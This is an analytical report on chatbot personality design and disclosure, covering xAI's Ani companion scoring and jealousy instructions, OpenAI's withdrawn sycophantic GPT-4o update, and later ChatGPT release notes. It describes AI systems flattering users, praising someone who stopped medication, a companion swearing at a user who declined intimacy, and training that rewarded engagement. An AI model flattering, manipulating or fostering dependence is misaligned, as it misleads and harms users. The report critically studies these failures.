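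xAI may have made Ani less explicit while adding an instruction to keep people talking. Readers would want a change log to show this, but the evidence for it is thin. When someone asked in January 2026 whether the prompts were made up, thedtvn replied, without offering proof, that they had leaked from xAI's app. Tech Dev Notes adds to the uncertainty by describing Ani as "subtly" overly possessive, which could come from another version of the prompt or from a tactful paraphrase. Further changes in 2026 are even harder to establish because xAI has no public change log for the companions' prompts.

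### What a prompt log would have missed

A public log would have worked well for the persona text. If xAI had included Ani in its repository, anyone could have read the lines about jealousy and adoration on launch day. They could also have dated the rewrite, and they wouldn't have had to rely on thedtvn's word.

A published system prompt for Ani would probably not have included the affection score. The grading prompts go to a separate model call, so xAI could have published Ani's full system prompt without them. The point thresholds and locked outfits are numbers and labels in the app's settings, so an engineer could move a reward from level 3 to level 5 without editing any prompt. Each block of settings also has a "group" label and a field marked "userID", which suggests that xAI could give different people different rules, as in an A/B test. If it did, a single published version would be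 accurate for only some users.

Notifications are also part of the app. The extracted settings contain no rules for them, so they can't show whether xAI used messages from Ani to bring people back. Notifications in other products can be confusing. *Playing Games with My Heart*, a study of companion apps, describes one where people can chat with each other as well as with characters, and its notifications don't make clear whether a message is from a person or a character.

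*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) also shows how hard it is to identify the source of a companion's behaviour from outside. The researchers recorded 171 instances of design that made characters seem human, such as suggestions that they had emotions or a physical past. They traced 67 to the app's interface and 84 to text the model had written, but could not separate the two in the other 20.

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk had repeatedly championed a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend conversing with Grok. This differs from retention, since someone who talks to Ani for an hour and never returns adds 3,600 seconds but nothing to day-30 retention. Although indirect, this account is the best evidence that the instructions served a business goal. Former employees also described a wider push to attract and keep users, in which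 xAI embraced sexual material. Bell reported in June 2026, in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, that "NSFW" uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic, a category much broader than the companions.

Training may have shaped the characters too. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's staff heard users' sexual conversations with Grok chatbots while training Grok for such interactions. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), an analysis of romantic AI platforms' policies, found that Grok's terms allow xAI to use people's communications for improvement and research. One user told Conger that he gave feedback on Ani in a private group chat that included xAI employees. If the model learned from such material to be more seductive, removing a line from the prompt might not have changed its behaviour much.

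### Whether users chose this knowingly

Defenders of the companions can point out that users choose to talk to Ani. At launch, people had to pay for a subscription and turn the feature on in their settings. The app also asked for a birth year to check that they were over 18, although they could enter a false one. One App Store reviewer installed Grok "just to try out Ani" and was delighted. A woman who talked to Valentine every day told Conger that she had become happier and more creative, and was writing poetry again. Alex Cardinell, who founded the companion app Nomi AI, argued that users can withdraw consent "extremely safely by just closing the app".

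This is a good defence of the romantic persona, since an adult who picks a flirtatious character wants flirtation, and some will enjoy the jealousy too. It is less convincing for the scoring rules. Someone who chooses Ani from a menu doesn't learn that their hardships earn points, that the same compliment will later be worth less, or that the company judges success by the seconds they spend talking. Other apps have similar hidden triggers. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that Nika AI's companion writes a journal entry about its feelings when a conversation passes fifty exchanges.

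Ani's levels were at least visible, and guides explained roughly how to reach higher ones. Games rarely publish their scoring formulas, and many players prefer to work them out, but games don't usually present points as another person's affection. xAI could have kept the exact numbers private and still told users which kinds of behaviour earned points and that the rewards were meant to encourage longer conversations.

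A user who closes the app to refuse intimacy also ends the conversation. Carlos, who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day, told Conger that he wanted to keep talking but without the intimacy, and explained that he was married. The chatbot swore at him and acted jealous, as xAI's prompt instructed. When he pointed out that Ani was an AI companion and this was real life, it reacted as if he had said "the most insulting thing possible". In August 2025 he deleted his chat history, which effectively erased Ani's memory of him.

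## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. The update changed the model through training, whereas xAI wrote Ani's jealousy into a prompt. OpenAI then published two post-mortems, and in November The New York Times ran its own account, based on interviews with dozens of current and former staff. Outsiders rarely learn this much about how a company chose one version of a chatbot over others, and very little of it is in the release notes.

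### From the release note to the post-mortems

Before April 2025, OpenAI's notes on GPT-4o ranged from conversational to almost empty. In August 2024 it announced an update that ChatGPT users tended to prefer, but admitted that it couldn't yet describe exactly how the responses differed. In January 2025 it said the model now used emoji a bit more. The note for the 27 March update ran to several paragraphs, mostly about coding, following instructions and clearer formatting.

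In a short entry for 25 April, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had become better at choosing when to save memories and at solving science and maths problems. OpenAI said it had also made "subtle changes to the way it responds" to make the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI gave no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify.

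Users noticed obvious flattery. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for feedback on an outline and getting increasingly extravagant praise, until ChatGPT called the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed this at first, then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea. When someone jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

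Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another user said that after an hour of conversation the model insisted they were a divine messenger. People share the most shocking replies, so these examples can't show how common such answers were, but readers of the release note would not have guessed that they were possible.

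| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What it told the public at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update | Nothing in the model log |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it | The release note and Altman's post |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and edited the system prompt late that night | Altman's post that recent updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying" |
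| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier model | A post on X by an employee about a first fix |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished restoring it, after about 24 hours | A release note and the first post-mortem |
| Friday 2 May | | The second post-mortem |

Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* gives the date of Altman's admission. For two days after that admission, the release notes still described the update only as an improvement.

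The log never recorded the Sunday-night edit to the prompt, although its 12 May entry does describe a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that made the model use its image tool more reliably. The 29 April entry links to the post-mortem of 2 May, so OpenAI must have edited the entry after its stated date, but nothing on the page marks the edit. The added link helps readers, but a company could also change its account of an event this way, and outsiders would need saved copies to notice.

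In the second post-mortem, OpenAI admitted that its notes hadn't contained enough information. It said it hadn't proactively announced the update because it had expected the changes to be fairly subtle. This is a little odd given Altman's post, but the staff who wrote the entry may well not have known what they were describing.

At launch, outsiders also could not test the April version of GPT-4o without ChatGPT's system prompt, which would have been their best way to separate the model's effects from the prompt's. OpenAI had made the March version available through the API, where people could test it without that prompt, but the April version was at first available only in ChatGPT.

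### How an extra reward signal can produce flattery

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several weighted reward signals. For the April update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It hasn't published the signals' weights.

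Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a plan to spend their savings on a café. ChatGPT could candidly point out that the rent would exceed the likely takings, or it could flatter the user by calling the plan inspired. The primary signal is 0.80 for the candid reply and 0.60 for the flattering one. The thumbs signal, which is the predicted chance that a user will approve, is 0.40 for the candid reply and 0.90 for the flattering one.

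If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the candid reply scores 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72. This is still higher than the flattering reply, which scores 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.66. Now suppose another team has a new signal, with a weight of 10%, that happens to favour agreeable replies just as strongly.

| Signals in use | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
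| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary 80%, thumbs 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Primary 90%, other new signal 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Primary 70%, thumbs 20%, other new signal 10% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each team tests its own change and finds that the model still favours the candid reply. When the company combines the two changes, the candid reply falls behind by 0.01. The primary signal still favours it as much as before, but no longer has enough weight to decide the outcome. The gap is small, but training compares replies like these many times and pushes the model in the same direction each time.

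OpenAI described something similar. Its teams test many small adjustments separately and then combine them in one model. The April update included changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. Although the second change in the example is a reward signal, the other changes in the update need not have been, since anything that moved the model in the same direction would have had a similar effect.

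Thumbs ratings have weaknesses as a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict them from single replies. Reward models usually learn from pairs, where a rater compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a compliment hasn't seen the candid answer they might have had instead. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. For example, someone who asks about their own plan for a café may not want to judge it as coolly as a stranger could.

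Users also rate replies before they can see the consequences. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The café owner rates the reply within seconds, so if the business fails a year later, the rating used to train the reward model won't reflect it.

It is unclear how new this use of ratings was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected ratings for a couple of years, seemed never to have trained on them in this way before. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought this was the first time and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. But in its first post-mortem, OpenAI listed thumbs ratings among the user signals it ordinarily uses to teach its models. Perhaps only their use as a separate reward signal was new, in which case earlier versions could have had milder effects of the same kind.

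Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, thought that the company should stop using feedback signals from users altogether. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces his argument that training any system hard enough on a score will push it towards shortcuts for raising that score. If the score comes from maths problems, the model may learn a trick that earns marks without real understanding, and the damage is limited. If the score comes from users, the shortcuts are ways of manipulating people. OpenAI defends the ratings on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, which is plausible. Lambert also finds the thumbs-down easier to interpret, since people click it when frustrated, whereas he suspects that thumbs-ups go to replies that bait people into engaging.

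Mowshowitz looked in OpenAI's second post-mortem for a promise to stop using user ratings as a reward and didn't find one. In the first, OpenAI had promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help if OpenAI could find out whether users were still satisfied with the chatbot's advice a year later. But a company can't easily ask hundreds of millions of people how they feel about last year's advice, and the closest measure in its logs is whether they still use the product. OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. If it used return visits, it would be correcting a bias towards flattery by training more directly for retention.

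### What the tests indicated, and why OpenAI launched

OpenAI tested the model in several ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, so they didn't cover cases such as a sincere user with a bad business plan very well.

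None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. This was strange because its Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and the company was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance. OpenAI could have started from existing work, since Georgetown Law points to two public datasets for measuring sycophancy, one of them from Anthropic. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, credited the company for admitting the omission plainly and hoped it would now test for every goal in the Spec.

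The A/B test with a small number of users also went well. OpenAI says it uses thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" to measure results in these trials. The thumbs ratings, at least, were hardly an independent measure, because the company had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. Good ratings in the trial were evidence that the training had worked, but OpenAI could learn little from them about whether the new replies were better for people.

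An average rating can also hide a serious problem. Lambert suggests that the new model might have been a better assistant for most purposes while failing badly at personal reflection and debate. If 95 conversations in 100 improve slightly and the other 5 become much worse, the average can still rise, and it will rise more if the users in those 5 like the responses.

The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff spend time talking to the model. Some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off. According to the second post-mortem, they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

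OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because some of its experts were uneasy. It wrote that it launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the ...", a decision it now calls wrong. Lambert has some sympathy, because he estimates that a release like this involves roughly a hundred or more separate measurements, and researchers build their careers on trusting measurements over gut feeling. Mowshowitz has much less sympathy and would give the expert testers a veto, because if they sense something wrong and nobody can explain it, the company doesn't yet understand what it is releasing. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative concerns block a launch goes part of the way towards this.

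OpenAI's post-mortem makes it easier to judge what went wrong in the launch decision than what went wrong in the training. Mowshowitz quotes John Pressman's complaint that OpenAI gave too little detail for outsiders to tell a minor slip from an emergency. Mowshowitz thinks there is enough detail about the launch decision to call it close to an emergency. OpenAI has said what it believes went wrong in the training, but it has not published an experiment in which it removed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and trained the model again.

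### The emergency edit to the prompt

Outsiders know the wording of the Sunday-night edit only because Pliny the Liberator had extracted ChatGPT's prompt before and after it. Willison (2025) compared the two copies. In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone during a conversation and to "match the user's vibe". In the new one, OpenAI told it to be direct, to engage "warmly yet honestly", and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

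OpenAI confirmed that the phrase about vibes in the old system prompt was not the cause, and other people reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. Willison, who had at first described the old text as the cause, added a correction. An instruction to mirror people had seemed a likely source of flattery, and Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI encouraged that reading when he posted that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". Georgetown Law's brief, published three months later, repeats McLaughlin's explanation without the correction, although it also covers the thumbs ratings.

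People looked for the cause in the text they could read, as they did with Grok that July. A public archive would probably have helped more with ChatGPT than it did with Grok. If OpenAI had published dated prompts, anyone could have checked how long ChatGPT had been instructed to match the user's vibe. An instruction that was already there while the chatbot behaved acceptably can't by itself explain a sudden change in late April, so readers would have had good reason to suspect the new model. The instruction may still have made matters worse once OpenAI had trained the model to please, which would fit both McLaughlin's remark and the correction.

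OpenAI wrote that the prompt edit reduced "much of the negative impact quickly". It published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much, and it started restoring the earlier model on Monday anyway. Editing a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and training had already given this model a tendency to please. The model would still follow an instruction against flattery using habits it learned when compliments were rewarded. It might drop the phrase "absolutely pivotal" and go on telling people that they were right to quit their jobs. Adler warned Goldman that training can fail in the same way, because a company that tries to teach a model not to be sycophantic may teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

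Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Goldman that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI couldn't do that over a weekend, but it could restore the previous weights, which would remove all the effects of the new training, including the improvements. The Claude tests described earlier also suggest that prompts are a limited fix, since a prompt curbed specific phrases better than it curbed a general habit of agreeing. Later sections cover experiments that compare prompts and training directly.

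### The New York Times account

For six months the public had only OpenAI's version of these events. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) then published the Times's investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

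According to the Times, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each built slightly differently. OpenAI chose the few that scored best for intelligence and safety and tested them with users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues objected and asked why it mattered whether people used it. The Times reports that by April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

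The two accounts agree on a good deal but differ in what they include:

| Point | OpenAI's post-mortems | Employees quoted anonymously by the Times |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users liked the model | Users preferred HH and were likelier to return daily (four employees) |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | The Model Behavior team told colleagues that HH felt off (a member of the team) |
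| Sycophancy before launch | Staff had discussed the risk for a while, but testers didn't explicitly flag it | The team set up a Slack channel to discuss it (three employees) |

The Times agrees with OpenAI on the cause, reporting that various teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

The evidence about the Slack channel is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's account. If the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone was discussing the model's sycophancy before launch, OpenAI's statement that testers had not explicitly flagged it seems misleading. Both accounts could be literally true, for instance if the team discussed the problem in Slack but nobody recorded it in the formal results of the hands-on tests. Either way, the people who decided to launch probably had a clearer warning than readers of the post-mortem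 would assume.

The Times also reports that the team found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language and to keep the conversation going. The release note had described GPT-4o as "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations. OpenAI may have been presenting the same behaviour to the public as an improvement. If so, the log did contain a trace of the change, but in words that nobody could have recognised as a warning.

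### The model that OpenAI restored

OpenAI wrote in its 29 April release note that it had reverted the most recent update. According to the Times, it went back to the late March version, which staff called GG. But on 27 April Altman had complained about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which included GG. The Times reported that OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

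OpenAI's description of the restored model's responses as "more balanced" may be fair, since HH, the withdrawn version, was by most accounts much worse. But it left readers with the impression that the problem was over. OpenAI did not mention in the log that its chief executive had criticized both versions for the same problem two days earlier.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The Times describes people who talked to the chatbot for many hours a day throughout the spring and summer. HH can't account for months of such use, because it was in general use for only about four days. Altman and other leaders had already been receiving puzzling emails in March, before HH existed, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The cases don't prove that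 GG or any other version caused a crisis, since people who are becoming ill may also turn to a chatbot. But an outsider who searched the release notes for the dangerous period would have wrongly settled on the clearly dated incident at the end of April.

Users quickly noticed the flattery in HH, the withdrawn update, because it was so blatant. The previous version, GG, had been the default for four weeks, with an encouraging release note, and had drawn a much weaker public reaction. A company that wanted to keep some of the benefit of flattery would do better with a version like GG than with one like HH. OpenAI ended up with roughly that kind of version, though there is no evidence that this was the reason.

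### Did OpenAI release the update because people came back?

Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reported that Mowshowitz was already accusing OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement" in early May. He inferred this from the model's behaviour and the use of thumbs ratings. The Times's four sources provided stronger evidence, a retention measurement on which the version OpenAI released had done well.

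Lambert had argued the opposite at about the same time as Mowshowitz, saying the change was a simple error in training and evaluation. He reported that a surprising number of well-respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made it intentionally and reversed it only because of the reaction. But he had talked to leading people who train chatbots' behaviour at several companies, and found that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". They were busy with more immediate problems, such as getting models to handle sensitive topics without refusing too much or too little.

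Lambert and the Times may both be right, because one group of people trains the candidate versions and another chooses which to release. If one version happened to flatter people more, and the product team released it because more users came back, retention would have shaped the chatbot even if the engineers who built it never thought about retention.

It is unclear how much the daily return rate counted in the decision. Users also preferred HH's responses, and OpenAI might have released it for that reason alone. The post-mortem mentions "positive signals" from users and, among the general measures, "usage patterns". Both phrases could include daily return, but OpenAI never mentions it there. The Times doesn't report the size of the difference, but even a small one would have been tempting. OpenAI then had 500 million weekly users, so if another 1% of them returned on a given day, ChatGPT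 would have had five million extra visitors.

OpenAI's withdrawal of HH is some evidence against the harshest reading, that the company cared only about retention. If its staff's figures were right, HH brought people back more often, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company was under heavy public criticism, and flattery that had become a joke might not have kept people for long. But a company that cared only about retention could have tried keeping the model and relying on the new prompt.

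OpenAI acknowledges that it tracks return visits. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave the Times the same reason the company had published in August 2025, that people return to a product they find useful. HH is a good test of that argument, because people returned to it more and OpenAI itself concluded that it was worse for them. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offers weaker evidence against the argument. It followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not be the cause, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more, but even then a high return rate would be poor evidence that a product is good for people.

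The measure remained important after the withdrawal. Four employees told the Times that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. An outsider interpreting any change to ChatGPT's personality from that autumn would want to know about this goal, which became public through a leak.

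In a Georgetown Law brief, former chief technologists of US consumer protection and antitrust agencies listed what outsiders still couldn't find out in July 2025: who had approved the update, which thresholds it had to meet, and how it compared with earlier models on OpenAI's own measures. They also asked how OpenAI had informed the people who received the bad replies. A release note is a poor way to inform them, because someone whom ChatGPT had praised for stopping their medication would have had to look up the log, find one sentence about "overly agreeable responses", and realise that it applied to them.

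The Times reported some of what OpenAI knew about the risk beforehand. In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI's staff argued over Replika, a companion app that used the company's technology and whose users became dependent on it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

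Courts may answer more of these questions. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about sycophancy and how the company maintains engagement, among other things, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and that they cite sycophancy as evidence that it worked to manipulate users and build dependency. To prove these allegations, the states will have to show intent, whereas the post-mortems describe a mistake. The most useful evidence would be the A/B results from April 2025 comparing HH's daily return rate with those of the versions that OpenAI rejected.

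## ChatGPT's release notes and Model Spec since the GPT-4o withdrawal

In its post-mortem of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, even subtle-seeming ones, and to explain their known limitations. Willison considered this the most important of the company's new precautions because ChatGPT's users would finally get proper release notes.

OpenAI has kept its promise to announce changes better than its promise to describe their known limitations. For a few weeks after the promise, it did both. In June 2025, for example, it warned that a voice update might slightly reduce audio quality, and that the voice still occasionally produced sounds resembling adverts or background music. Between August 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI published eleven notes on the tone or manner of ChatGPT's default model, but none of the nine from November 2025 onwards describes a known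 limitation.

Outsiders can't count the updates OpenAI never announced, but they can find some gaps in its release notes by comparing them with the company's other statements. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI announced in a blog post that ChatGPT would start suggesting breaks during long sessions. The release notes have no entry for this, which is odd because a feature meant to shorten sessions would reflect well on the company. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, was coming soon, but the notes don't record its release either.

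Readers also need to check both the ChatGPT Release Notes, which cover the whole product, and the Model Release Notes, which cover models and revisions to the Model Spec. In August 2026 the Model Release Notes had no entry for the launch of GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.5 Instant, although both had become defaults in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT Release Notes have no entry for June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini and went back to the earlier one.

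Five entries on personality or attachment give a fair idea of what the ChatGPT log contains:

| Date | Change | Measurement in the entry | Reason in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5's default personality becomes "warmer and more familiar" | No increase in sycophancy on internal tests, without figures | Users found GPT-5 too reserved and professional |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant gets better at recognising and supporting people in distress | As good as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions, without figures | To calm conversations and point people to real-world help |
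| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 becomes "smarter and more conversational" | None | None |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | None | None, but there is a link to a blog post |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 arrives in ordinary chats, with visuals and interactive elements | None | To fit the format of an answer to the question |

### The warmer GPT-5 and GPT-5.1

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. The release notes described it as a single system that combined the best of OpenAI's earlier models, but did not mention that GPT-4o was being removed from the model picker. Five days later, OpenAI wrote in the notes that "4o is back in the model picker for all paid users by default".

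Three days later, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer. In one of its best release notes, it described the users' complaint, said the difference should feel subtle, and gave "Good question" and "Great start" as examples of the new phrases. It also reported that the update did not increase sycophancy on the internal tests it had used for the system card.

OpenAI didn't specify in the note which part of ChatGPT it changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that the new tone would reach users worldwide within a day. That speed is consistent with an edit to the system prompt, but OpenAI could also have retrained the model during the previous week and released it quickly.

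The measurement is hard to interpret because OpenAI's August note defined sycophancy narrowly, as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". In May, OpenAI had used the word more broadly, to include validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. If its tests followed the narrower definition, they could have missed a case where ChatGPT encouraged someone to send a furious email to their manager without complimenting them. OpenAI may well have tested for more than the note describes, but the note includes no figures or sample questions.

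Outsiders mostly added reactions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported that there was already a backlash. In August some users found GPT-5 cold and others disliked the update meant to fix that, so OpenAI could have cited "user feedback" to justify a change in either direction.

The November note was much less informative. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.1 described the Instant model as "now warmer by default and more conversational". The note also used "conversational", but it mentioned warmth only as something users might soon be able to adjust. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that OpenAI also wanted the model to be "more enjoyable to talk to", and pointed out that users had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and had rebelled when it changed.

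On 11 December OpenAI wrote in the entry for GPT-5.2 that the model kept the "warmer, more conversational tone" of GPT-5.1 Instant. Someone who relied on the log would have learned about the added warmth a month late.

OpenAI kept adjusting the conversational style of ChatGPT's default model in 2026. In January it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing an unpublished prompt, and 19 days later it made the model's tone more measured. The January edit may have gone too far, or OpenAI may have planned both changes from the start. On 3 March it replaced the model with GPT-5.3 Instant, which it said gives fewer needless caveats and "directly reflects user feedback". OpenAI didn't say whether that feedback came from ratings, complaints or usage.

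### Distress, and a change of model that users didn't choose

OpenAI said that for the update of 3 October 2025 it had trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately, with guidance from mental health experts.

OpenAI published figures 24 days later in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). It had worked with more than 170 experts and had reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. This is a large improvement, but the percentage doesn't show how many bad responses remained. If 20 in every 100 responses to people in distress had fallen short before, 4 to 7 still would. OpenAI also wrote the standard it used to judge the responses.

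OpenAI also disclosed in the October note that it was now sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen automatic selection or a model without reasoning. It had previously sent these parts to its slower reasoning models, even if the user had picked another model. OpenAI had described the earlier practice in a blog post, but the log has no earlier entry for it.

Switching models within a conversation matters for anyone trying to compare models from outside. GPT-4o was one of the models without reasoning. A person who chose it for its personality, and then wrote that they couldn't cope any more, could get an answer from GPT-5 Instant. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. A user who didn't ask might conclude that OpenAI had changed GPT-4o, when it had switched them to another model for part of the conversation.

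The routing was probably good for many of these users, given OpenAI's results. It is also evidence against the idea that OpenAI gave people whatever they found most engaging, since it overrode their choice of model when they might have been most attached to it.

### Retiring GPT-4o and the older voices

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It later said it generally keeps a model for 90 days after releasing a successor. GPT-4o remained for six months after GPT-5's release, so users could have expected its removal, despite the short notice of the date.

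The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model* reports that people objected and that some described the model's personality as emotionally important to them. In the log, OpenAI listed GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini under the heading "Retiring GPT-4o and other legacy models" and did not mention users' attachment to GPT-4o. Readers had to follow a link for the explanation.

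A company that cared only about retention would be unlikely to remove a model that people love, unless its users, however devoted, were too few to have much effect on the overall return rate. The release notes don't include how many people still used GPT-4o or how many of them would leave ChatGPT, so readers can't use them to estimate the effect on OpenAI's retention. According to the notice, nothing would change in the API for the time being, so outsiders could still compare GPT-4o with its successors.

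OpenAI was more open about its older voices. In August 2025 it announced that it would retire Standard Voice in 30 days. In September it postponed this, explaining in its release notes that the voice was "special to some folks". An entry of 10 November 2026 in *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of the notes, sets 11 December as the new retirement date for both Standard Voice and the newer Advanced Voice. OpenAI explains that voice use has almost doubled since it introduced a new voice model, GPT-Live, in July, and that nearly everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT now uses GPT-Live.

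### What the GPT-6 notes leave out

OpenAI's first GPT-6 note, on 3 September 2026, covered coding, research, computer use and long tasks. On 7 October, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ordinary chats, explaining in a release note that answers could now include diagrams, calculators and games, and that the model could begin answering while still thinking. Neither note describes the model's tone, warmth or habit of asking questions.

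A new generation of models is unlikely to have kept exactly the manner of the old one. OpenAI may have tried to hold the personality steady and thought there was nothing to announce. If so, a sentence saying it had tested for this, like the one on sycophancy in August 2025, would have been useful. Free and paying users received different models, so OpenAI would have needed to test both.

The October change could also affect how much people use ChatGPT. A game or an adjustable chart gives people a reason to stay on the page after reading the answer, but it may also save them follow-up questions. OpenAI could measure the effect with an A/B test, but it reported no results in the note.

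### A hidden rule against closing offers

OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompt. In August 2025 outsiders extracted the one for GPT-5, though the extracted wording may not be exact. It prohibited ending replies with "opt-in questions or hedging closers" and listed banned phrases, including "would you like me to" and "if you want, I can". ChatGPT was to ask at most one necessary question, at the start of its reply, and to take an obvious next step without asking.

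If the text is genuine, OpenAI was using the prompt to curb the model's habit of making closing offers, since a company has little reason to ban half a dozen versions of a phrase that its model rarely produces. The habit most likely came from training, because it would be strange for OpenAI to request these offers in one part of a prompt and forbid them in another. But Anthropic did find contradictory instructions in its own prompts for Claude Code, so this isn't certain.

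With the rule in place, someone who asked for a packing list for a week in Norway should have received only the list, perhaps with a rain jacket added. Without the rule, the same model might have ended by offering to turn the list into a checklist. OpenAI could have made this change by deleting a few lines, without retraining the model or logging the change.

The later release notes suggest that the rule did not solve the problem. When OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, one of its examples was "If you want…", which closely matches a phrase on the list from seven months earlier. Either OpenAI had dropped the rule by then or the newer model wasn't following it well enough. Two of the other examples, "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…", are closer to clickbait headlines. OpenAI had launched the model 13 days earlier without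 mentioning the teasers in its launch note. In May it said that GPT-5.5 Instant asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

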